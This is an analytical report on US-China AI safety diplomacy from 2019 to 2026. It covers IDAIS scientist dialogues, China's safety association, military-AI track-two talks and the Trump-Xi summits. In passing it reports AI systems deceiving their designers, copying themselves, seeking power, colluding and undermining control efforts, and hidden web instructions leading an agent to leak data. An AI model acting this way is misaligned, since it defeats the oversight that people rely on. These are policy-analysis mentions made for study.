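| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of criminals, terrorists and lone individuals | Testing and delayed release under a legal agreement; testing capacity in each leading country; screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

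The Chinese group soon grew larger and better connected. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories for the first statement, only four of them at Chinese institutions. Five months later, 13 people from China signed the Beijing statement. They included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, and senior people from Zhipu AI, RealAI and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the group presented its proposals to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.ai. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account, records that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is weak evidence of support, because expressing enthusiasm at a meeting with Turing Award winners did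 not commit the officials to anything.

The meetings are mostly track two, but the Venice meeting was track 1.5 because a serving official of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed its statement.

### The Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions:

- **Copying and self-improvement.** Systems must lack the ability to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. The ban covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
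- **Power.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it can or will cross the other lines.

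The red lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, which a developer can test for before anyone is harmed, while the one on power forbids an action, which a tester may not see until the system is in use. The other red lines depend on the one on deception, because a system that hid its abilities could pass every other test.

Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave the thresholds open. The signatories knew this and asked for ways to measure each line before any system came close to it. That work has not kept up with the systems' abilities. At the London meeting two years later, scientists wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out cyberattacks that used to take specialists weeks, and could exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Those systems were therefore at least close to the cyberattack line, and the governments had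 no agreed response.

A sceptical state would also find the proposed enforcement hard to accept, because countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their AI rules too weak. China already complains of export blacklists and of standards written by others, and could easily see such an audit as another way to shut out its companies.

### From red lines to criminals and terrorists

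IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Venice, 2024) deals more directly with distrust between governments. The signatories asked states to treat safety as an area where their scientists could work together, separate from their competition over AI. They also proposed "early-warning thresholds". Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of more capable models would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince scientists the system was safe. The signatories also wanted research into methods that let one state check another's claims without learning its secrets.

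The scientists in Shanghai were more alarmed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that the earlier statements had placed most of the risks in the future, whereas the Shanghai statement said that some existing systems had already shown they could and would undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Signatories included Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. IDAIS also lists two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that tests models and helps write China's standards.

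Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned of AI's dangers for years, came to Shanghai for the dialogue and a large AI conference that followed. He and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary and one of the Politburo's 24 members, and Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology. Few foreign scientists get that kind of access. The official readouts mention safety but not the specific risks discussed, so they do not show whether Hinton raised loss of control with Chen.

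In London in April 2026, the subject changed to AI-driven attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full statement. Its signatories predicted that within a year people with very few resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of a state. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability levels that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put these in a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises. Delay matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once they are public. The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

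The London proposals are easier for both governments to accept because they target criminals and terrorists and let each country test models at home. But loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, now appears mainly as a future risk of which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. A group that wants governments to listen may gradually shift its focus to the risks they already fear.

Contact also continues between meetings. In March 2026 Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

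### How China got a safety institute

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the best account of what these contacts led to in China. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. It describes Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as policy entrepreneurs, people who use their standing to get an idea adopted. All four are known abroad and in Beijing. Xi has sent Yao a public letter of praise, Xue chaired the body that wrote a set of ethical norms for the science ministry in 2021, and Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on AI.

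In November 2023 Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and controversially invited China. Britain and the United States used the occasion to announce AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The announcements gave Chinese advocates something concrete to ask for. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, Max Tegmark, an American physicist who had signed the first IDAIS statement, prompted several Chinese panellists to speak in favour of a Chinese institute. In July the Communist Party's leadership made creating an AI safety supervision system one of its goals for the next five years. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some set up websites that claimed the title.

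In February 2025, on the margins of an AI summit in Paris, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It is a coalition that includes Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, so the government did not have to choose between them. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes from existing organisations. One of CnAISDA's main concerns is the difficulty of keeping advanced AI under control, which the French and Indian announcements did not mention.

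Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. They suspect that the government backed it largely to take part in the international discussion, and less because it feared a catastrophe. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA does not test models, though several of its members do.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest proposed the July 2025 AI conference in Shanghai as an early test of the domestic influence of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The result was mixed. CnAISDA ran a session on development and safety, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. There, an official of China's economic planning agency became the first to confirm publicly that institutions had founded the association "with the support of the government". Five more companies signed the voluntary safety commitments, bringing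 the total to 22, but the new promise to prevent "frontier" risks did not specify what those were. Nobody announced compulsory tests. In October, the same researchers still saw obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence (*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, 2025).

### Safety in the government's terms

In 2024, Yao told an audience in Shanghai that humans had found a way to create a new and far more powerful species, which would eliminate them if they did nothing. A year later, he gave listeners there an argument that a mayor can put into a development plan. He said the city could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance and attract experts from abroad, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

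Other advocates have also adapted their case. The Chinese association has "development" in its name. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, promotes what he calls the "45-degree law", which holds that safety should improve in proportion to capability, following the diagonal on a graph of the two. Under this principle, nobody has to slow down as long as safety keeps pace, which is probably why the planning official praised it at the 2025 conference.

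Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the same laboratory, published a commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet and AI regulator. He argued that China's AI safety framework had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. China Daily reports that he listed national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity among the framework's aims. An official who finds extinction far-fetched can still support the first two aims.

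Ideas can change when officials take them up. The first IDAIS statement, in 2023, called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that it benefits everyone and all countries should help pay for it. Xue led the drafting of a Chinese paper on the same theme in July 2024, and participants at the Venice meeting made it a headline. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang said that AI itself should be an international public good, and linked this to helping poorer countries use it. He may not have taken the phrase from the scientists, but if he did, he turned an argument for joint work on safety into one for wider access to AI.

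The term "human control" has a similar problem. The day before Xi's speech on AI in July 2026, the Communist Party's main theory journal published an essay that used the term. According to DigiChina, human control in the essay seems to include preserving people's own judgement and power in an age of AI. A government could pursue that aim by teaching students not to rely on chatbots, without testing whether a model resists being shut down.

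### A framework and a growing number of papers

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, the Beijing-based organisation that also counts dialogues, published a risk framework for developers of general-purpose AI. It sets red lines and earlier warning signs for several dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research by AI systems
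- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

A companion report tested 18 leading models for signs that they had reached either level.

The framework passes most of the tests of influence in the previous section. The dangers it covers are much the same as those in the Beijing red lines, and its two levels resemble the thresholds proposed in Venice. Two researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement ten months earlier, early enough to act on it. But Zhou had proposed "yellow" and red lines in July 2024, before the Venice meeting, and AI companies abroad were already using similar thresholds, so the laboratory could have taken the structure from them. The Beijing meeting in March 2024 is more likely to have influenced the choice of dangers, because self-replication and deception are not obvious things for a Chinese institution to test for. The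 framework is guidance that developers do not have to follow.

Chinese research on AI safety has grown too, though it is hard to say by how much. The spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* reported an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and identified 11 research groups that wrote a substantial share of them. That average covers only one period, so measuring growth would require counting papers from another period in the same way.

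Counting Chinese AI safety papers requires a rule for which ones to include. A paper on detecting deception by a model clearly belongs, but a paper on making a model refuse certain requests could be about bomb recipes or censorship. The count also depends on whether a paper with authors in both Beijing and Oxford is treated as Chinese. If all Chinese AI research grows as fast as safety research, an increase in safety papers does not mean that scientists care more about safety than before.

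Other evidence does suggest a change in what researchers work on. Singer and colleagues noticed an increase in safety papers by 2023, including surveys of methods for aligning AI with people's intentions and a set of test questions covering weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Discussion at the Shanghai conference has been steadier, with Concordia AI finding 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025. More papers do not automatically make models safer. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported from its own monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was stagnating.

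Concordia writes most of the regular English-language reports on Chinese AI safety used here, and it takes part in the events it describes. Its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, and its staff helped write the framework. It is therefore not neutral about whether the movement is succeeding, though its counts may still be accurate.

### What Chinese regulators still worry about

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out safety evaluations, mainly to keep out politically sensitive content. Experts had some influence on amendments to these rules, according to an interview cited in Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The final version was less restrictive than the draft and gave development as much emphasis as safety, so expert advice may have made the rules looser. According to the same interview, China does not require regular red-teaming,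 in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government promptly.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts in a long report that very advanced AI could escape human control, but ranks this danger as a medium-to-low priority on the grounds that it is unlikely in the near term. That is a reasonable ranking for a ministry with a limited budget. The IDAIS scientists would object that countries need to prepare before a dangerous capability exists, because tests and emergency plans take years to develop. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how soon the danger will come and partly about how much warning there will be.

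When an AI agent called OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, Chinese authorities issued sensible warnings about familiar information security and content risks. The national cybersecurity response team warned of malicious add-ons and of hidden instructions on web pages that could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" warned that the agent could spread misinformation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes both warnings.

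Legislation has not gone much further. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law that created no new legal requirements, and that a standards body issued guidelines on AI emergencies that mention frontier risks only briefly. The legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft of an AI law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

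Official guidance has changed more than the law. The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's main cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, mentioned AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control only as an extreme scenario (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds that version 2.0, released in September 2025, shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the party's constant attention to information content. The committee released version 3.0 in September 2026, the same month that Concordia reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control. Chinese officials can now raise the subject without seeming eccentric, although developers are still free to release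 models without testing for it.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Some Chinese technical experts worried about catastrophic AI in the late 2010s, before IDAIS existed, and China's 2021 ethical norms already required AI to stay under human control. Within weeks of the first IDAIS meeting, Shanghai and Guangdong published AI policies that provided for early warning of risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*). That is too soon for the meeting to have prompted them. Around the same time, a Chinese vice minister at Bletchley called for human control of AI and cited an initiative his government had launched a few weeks earlier (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*).

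The technology itself was another influence. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia said in the podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* that discussion of frontier safety took off in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Chinese scientists could use ChatGPT and draw their own conclusions. This explanation also fits Xiaomeng Lu's point that Chinese officials took safety more seriously as their country's models caught up.

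Leaders also hear from people outside the IDAIS circle. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. At the Shanghai conference that July, he warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. He signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. He does not seem to have spoken publicly about frontier safety before then, so it is not publicly known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

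The national institute is the hardest development to explain without foreign contact. China wanted a counterpart to the safety institutes because other countries had them, and the experts who built it had met their foreign colleagues repeatedly. The government also had its own reason to agree, since an association that speaks for China abroad costs little and restricts no Chinese company. The advocates probably asked for an institute because of the foreign examples, and the government probably decided whether to approve it based on national interest.

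The effect of IDAIS is harder to isolate. Yao and Xue also wrote an article on extreme AI risks with Bengio for *Science*, and Zeng served on a UN advisory body, so they would have met many of the same people without IDAIS. The series may have made their views more precise and shown officials that famous foreigners shared those views, and both would have been useful in Beijing.

Xi's statements do not settle whether the dialogues influenced Chinese policy. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI, quotes his call in July 2026 for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Venice signatories had asked for similar measures. But the party leadership had already discussed AI safety alongside pandemics and cybersecurity in 2024, and officials who plan for those risks have little need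 for scientists to tell them about early warning. Compulsory tests for self-replication or deception would be much better evidence of the dialogues' influence, because such tests are of no use for censorship.

### Pressing Washington

American advocates have had less help from IDAIS. None of its five meetings took place in the United States, and IDAIS reports sessions with senior Chinese officials but none with senior American ones. But American scientists can lobby in public, and some have used contact with China to do so.

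In late April 2026, three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology shortly before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, they wrote that they had made "the American case" on the danger and had found a basis for structured talks that would serve both countries. The account suited an administration that fears losing its lead, because it presented safety as a national interest and offered some evidence that China might cooperate.

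The trip cannot explain the administration's own interest in the subject. While the researchers were still in China, a Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent reported that officials were already monitoring AI risks, including runaway systems. Earlier advice from scientists may have contributed to this monitoring, but so may the security agencies' concerns about hacking.

Companies have pressed for rules too. Hart reported in The Verge that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had signed an open letter asking Congress to close a gap in the country's defences against biological weapons. Their agreement carried some weight because they are fierce competitors and know what their models can do. But they wrote to Congress rather than the president, and their subject was terrorism, on which almost everyone agrees. Like the London signatories, they may have picked the danger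 politicians find easiest to act on.

Trump's executive order on early access to frontier models followed in June. It fits what safety researchers had asked for, but voluntary access also suits the companies that give it and the security agencies that get it, so the order could have come about without the researchers. The United States took part only at working level in the United Nations dialogue in July. Tanner and colleagues report that the White House adviser who spoke for it emphasised adoption and economic growth.

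## From unofficial to official AI talks between the United States and China

The Trump administration sent only working-level officials to the United Nations dialogue in July 2026, but two months earlier it had agreed to talk to China directly about AI. By then American and Chinese experts had been meeting unofficially for seven years. The order of events is fairly easy to establish, but it is much harder to tell how far the experts helped to bring about the official talks, because most of the people who credit them took part in the meetings.

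| Date | Step | Rung on the ladder of participation |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua hold unofficial meetings on AI and national security | Participants inform officials |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi endorse official talks on AI | A promise that governments will talk |
| May 2024 | Delegations meet in Geneva | Governments talk |
| May 2024 | Military-AI experts meet in Thailand | Participants brief officials |
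| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Governments issue a statement |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to start a new dialogue | A promise that governments will talk |
| 20 September 2026 | Delegations discuss AI at trade talks in New York | Governments talk |
| Late September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on a regular dialogue and an incident channel | A statement, and a promise of a working mechanism |
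| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Governments talk, then describe the result differently |

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The longest-running dialogue is between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which Brookings published weeks before the first official talks in 2024, describes how the two teams worked. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries and continued through the pandemic and a change of American president. Participants include Ryan Hass and David Edelman on the American side and Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, on the Chinese side.

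The teams wanted to learn how each country decides to use AI in national security, and whether both could accept common limits. By early 2024 they had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law, especially the rules against attacking civilians and against causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also agreed on "appropriate" human oversight or control of such weapons, which almost any government could accept because it can decide for itself what is appropriate. They were more definite about nuclear weapons, agreeing that people, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use them and bear responsibility for it.

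The teams found that they also needed a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, including lethality, autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction. They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published instead of trying to write shared ones. Officials can use a comparison to see how the other government uses a word, and neither team has to compromise to produce it. A shared definition might have looked more like progress, but it would have had to be vague enough for both teams to accept.

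Brookings wrote that the teams had worked discreetly, partly to help the governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. This makes the dialogue a first step towards official talks. Hass told Brookings' podcast that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others suddenly achieved a lot.

### The meeting in Thailand

Another group of experts met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the time of the official talks in Geneva. Their series of meetings had covered AI since about 2018. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with two American participants. They were Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who spoke anonymously.

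According to the former official, the Chinese participants wanted to start with broad principles, and the Americans used simulations to show that principles were not enough. In one exercise, an algorithm's mistake caused an imaginary country's weapon to kill a pilot from another country. The participants quickly saw that in a crisis nobody would believe this was an accident unless the country had already shown how it designs and tests its weapons. The former official thinks this was an eye-opener for the Chinese.

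The group then worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan said the two sides had been talking past each other until they put their definitions in writing. For example, an American would say "system" and a Chinese participant would use a term that translates as "platform".

By 2024 the American and Chinese experts were drafting standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other investigate its armed forces, so the experts needed a way for each to trust that the other had found the cause of an accident and would keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. The American participants hoped to finish the draft standards in Thailand and then start on AI's role in chemical and biological weapons.

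The talks could be unpleasant. When one discussion turned to acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested that weapons should be 75 per cent safe. The Americans objected to a one-in-four chance of an accident, and he asked whether the result would be "One dead American?" He may have been joking. The former official called him "a Chinese official", and if he was still in government, that meeting was track 1.5.

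This group's link to government is better documented than that of the Brookings teams. The Americans met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before they left for Thailand, and planned to meet them again afterwards. The former official assumes that someone on the Chinese side at every meeting is collecting information on the Americans, and is content with that because a report through Chinese intelligence would deliver the Americans' ideas faster.

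The group's largest claim is that, without track two dialogues, AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the Biden-Xi summit in November 2023. A participant told DefenseScoop this anonymously. The explanation is sensible, since AI is complicated and officials will not recommend a subject to their president until they are comfortable with it. But DefenseScoop quotes no serving official who confirms the claim, and officials in both governments already had other strong reasons to think about AI. ChatGPT had been available for a year, and Britain had held its Bletchley summit, with a Chinese vice minister present, two weeks earlier.

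### Geneva and Lima, 2024

On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi endorsed official AI talks, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. Each government published its own readout. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector.

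Hass called this attempt "shambolic" because the diplomats had not agreed in advance on what to discuss. The choice of delegates made matters worse. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade.

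The delegations differed because the governments wanted different things. The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led China's side, with the agencies that deal with AI in a supporting role. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, as it had used climate talks before. Washington wanted a specialised channel on AI risks. American officials with questions about testing models may well have been talking to diplomats who wanted to discuss chip controls.

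Geopolitechs judges the meeting more favourably than Hass does, and considers it an achievement that the two governments sat down calmly at all. Both judgements can be right about a first meeting. But the governments arrived in Geneva without a common agenda, which casts doubt on the view that the unofficial dialogues had prepared them for official talks. The experts had spent five years finding out what each side meant by its terms, and Brookings had just published a list of subjects for the officials, including human oversight of military AI, cyberattacks on hospitals and dams, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes.

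In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima for the last time as presidents. The White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This public statement brought the governments to the fifth rung of the ladder.

### Did the experts write the nuclear statement?

The nuclear statement is the most promising case of transfer from the unofficial dialogues to official talks, so it is worth applying the four tests used earlier for the Cold War. The timing fits well, because the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on human control of nuclear use, and Brookings had published this, more than half a year before Lima.

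The presidents also used almost the same words as the teams, who wrote that humans must "maintain control over" the final decision to use nuclear weapons. But the idea is so simple that officials could easily have had it themselves. The match would be stronger evidence of influence if the presidents had adopted something unusual or technical, such as one of the draft rules for investigating accidents.

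Former officials in both dialogues could talk to old colleagues "over a beer", as the anonymous participant put it, but nobody is publicly known to have taken the nuclear formula to the White House, and neither Brookings nor DefenseScoop names anyone. Even less is known about the Chinese side. The Tsinghua participants presumably reported to someone, but nobody has said who read the report or what became of it.

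The rival explanations are strong. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government wanted to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons for its own reasons, and that neither made its policy depend on the other's. They say diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Their article, which Brookings published, does not mention the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. A departing president and his guest also had an obvious reason to want a statement that sounded important and required no concessions from either of them.

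That leaves a smaller role for track two. Before a government proposes a sentence for a summit, it wants to know that the other side is unlikely to refuse, and the dialogue could have given it some of that confidence. But the governments had also met in Geneva, and AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits that official meeting with producing the agreement. The experts may have helped, but no public evidence shows that their help was necessary.

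### Two years without official talks

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in a dialogue on AI safety. It talked to China mainly about chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official conversation on the subject.

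The unofficial talks continued, and Chinese experts also publicly asked for official ones. In January 2026, at Davos, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the governments to resume their dialogue. In February, Fu Ying, the former vice minister who had signed the Beijing red lines, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference.

The gap in official talks makes it easier to judge what track two dialogue can do. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue was running when Biden and Xi agreed to talk, when Trump's administration let the talks lapse, and when it revived them, so the dialogue cannot by itself explain why official talks stopped or resumed. At most, it explains why participants had ideas ready when the governments became interested again.

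### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House did not formally announce it at the time, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" covering best practice for AI and keeping powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

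Trump seemed less sure. Asked on Fox News about joint guardrails, he said it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other", but a moment later he said he wanted some anyway. Guo gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. The leaders had promised to talk, which is roughly what Biden and Xi had done in November 2023.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's seven most senior leaders. They worried that he would make the first meeting political, and advised Washington to match any senior official with one of its own and to bring technical experts. They also wanted the two sides to exchange methods without trading concessions, and to leave chip controls out of the talks. Each country could then adopt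 a useful test without waiting for the other.

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the US-China AI talks would take place before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Xiao complained on 3 September that Beijing had still not publicly stated its aims, which left the Americans to shape most of the agenda.

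### New York and Washington, September 2026

Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the talks would be the first of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. The governments instead held them during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on Sunday 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade and covers AI in a single sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry later confirmed, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the economic and trade consultations.

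This arrangement solved one of Geneva's problems, because He and Bessent had similar rank and already knew each other's agendas, but it may have created others. Neither Chinese account mentions technical experts. The officials who discuss AI safety now also negotiate over tariffs and technology, which MacCarthy and Schonander had warned against, so it will be hard to keep concessions on one subject out of talks on the other.

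Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and the White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September. According to the summary in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and set up a channel for incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) gives November as the deadline for the next exchange. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

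Berkowitz points out that the fact sheet does not specify which incidents would justify using the channel, or what one government would have to tell the other. The governments had agreed to create the channel but left these questions for later. The experts in Thailand had been working on the same questions for military accidents.

### Shenzhen: four accounts of one conversation

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out his hopes for the next summit, including an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an hour-long meeting at which Trump also brought up farm exports, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, which left little time for AI.

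The participants have described that part of the conversation in several ways:

| Account | What the leaders agreed or said about AI | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese readout, 19 November | Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control | Not mentioned |
| Trump to NBC, after the summit | He and Xi agreed that guardrails are good | Not mentioned |
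| Bessent to CNBC, 20 November | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | The main point |
| Trump to reporters, 20 November | He and Xi will create "joint guardrails" | Not specified |

According to the Chinese readout, which Global Times (2026) took from the state news agency, Xi called for human control of AI. The readout does not record that Trump agreed. Bessent's account is the only one with a specific military commitment, and his wording shifted within a single interview. Reuters quotes him as saying first that people should take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Under the broader version, a ship's computer could not shoot down an incoming missile without a sailor's approval, but under the narrower one it could.

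As VOA noted, no written statement from the talks includes the military agreement. The White House did publish a declaration from Shenzhen by Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin, who joined them for a three-way meeting. Its main points, as listed in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026), cover nuclear war, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts, but not AI.

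Trump described the guardrails even less precisely than Bessent described the military agreement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were good. The next day he told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

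These accounts do not contradict each other. Xi may have spoken about human control in general, and Trump or Bessent may have agreed and given military decisions as the main example. Bessent may also have remembered the conversation as more definite than it was. In Lima, the White House put one sentence about nuclear weapons in writing, so that 2024 statement is still firmer than anything known to have come out of Shenzhen. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how the military agreement would work or be monitored.

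### The November round and the channel

United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue and were preparing it, partly online, through their trade consultations. Whether the meeting took place is unconfirmed. The newspaper also differed from the White House on what was promised in September, reporting that the next round was due in the last quarter of the year, which would allow a December meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

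An hour between two presidents in Shenzhen, with trade and Taiwan also on the agenda, leaves no time for their officials to compare methods of testing models. The Trump administration could perhaps claim that the meeting fulfilled the promise, but that would be a generous reading, based on Bessent's earlier statement that it would "advance" the dialogue.

There is no public sign that the incident channel is operating. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two countries had agreed to establish, so the governments have promised to reach the sixth rung of the ladder but have not done so.

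### Why the talks resumed in 2026

New hacking capabilities best explain the timing of the talks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in efforts to restart the talks. The announcement came five weeks before Trump went to Beijing. Bessent mentioned Mythos in the interview where he described the coming talks. On 13 May an essay by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI was advancing.

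Mythos gave each government a reason to talk. Bessent worried that criminals would get hold of similar models. China was left out of the scheme Anthropic had set up to help organisations, eventually 150 of them in 15 countries, defend their systems against attacks that Mythos made possible. No Chinese institution was included, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Because China could not test such a dangerous model itself, it had good reason to want a warning from a government that could.

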